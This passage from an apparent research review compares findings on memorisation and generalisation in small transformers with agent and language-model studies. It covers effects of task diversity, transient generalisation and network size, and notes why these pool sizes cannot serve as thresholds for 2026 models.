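### Which small-transformer findings larger studies have checked

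The agent and language-model studies support the main effect of task diversity, but they leave much of the detailed picture untested:

| Finding in small transformers | Agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| More training tasks improve results on held-out tasks | Confirmed in several environments | Confirmed for training environments, with models of up to 7 billion weights |
| Small pools lead to task identification | Supported by OmniRL | Not tested in these studies |
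| Generalisation can be transient | Found in OmniRL with up to 10,000 tasks | Not tested in these studies |
| Above a threshold, more training no longer favours memorisation | Unclear, as the OmniRL runs were too short | Not tested in these studies |
| Outputs match an ideal memoriser or generaliser | No comparison with both predictors | No computable ideal for natural text |
| Learning speed and capacity set separate limits | Not tested in these studies | Not tested in these studies |

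The effect of network size is also unsettled. Larger networks could memorise larger pools in regression, but in Procgen they did better on new levels after training on only 500 levels, so extra capacity does not always lead to more memorisation.

The pool sizes in these experiments cannot be used as thresholds for current language models. The largest model that Zeng and colleagues trained dates from 2024, and their count of 256 environments excludes all the tasks in the pretraining text. A comparable experiment on the flagship models of 2026 would need a record of the training tasks, several versions of each model trained on different numbers of them, and new tasks that the pretraining text did not cover.
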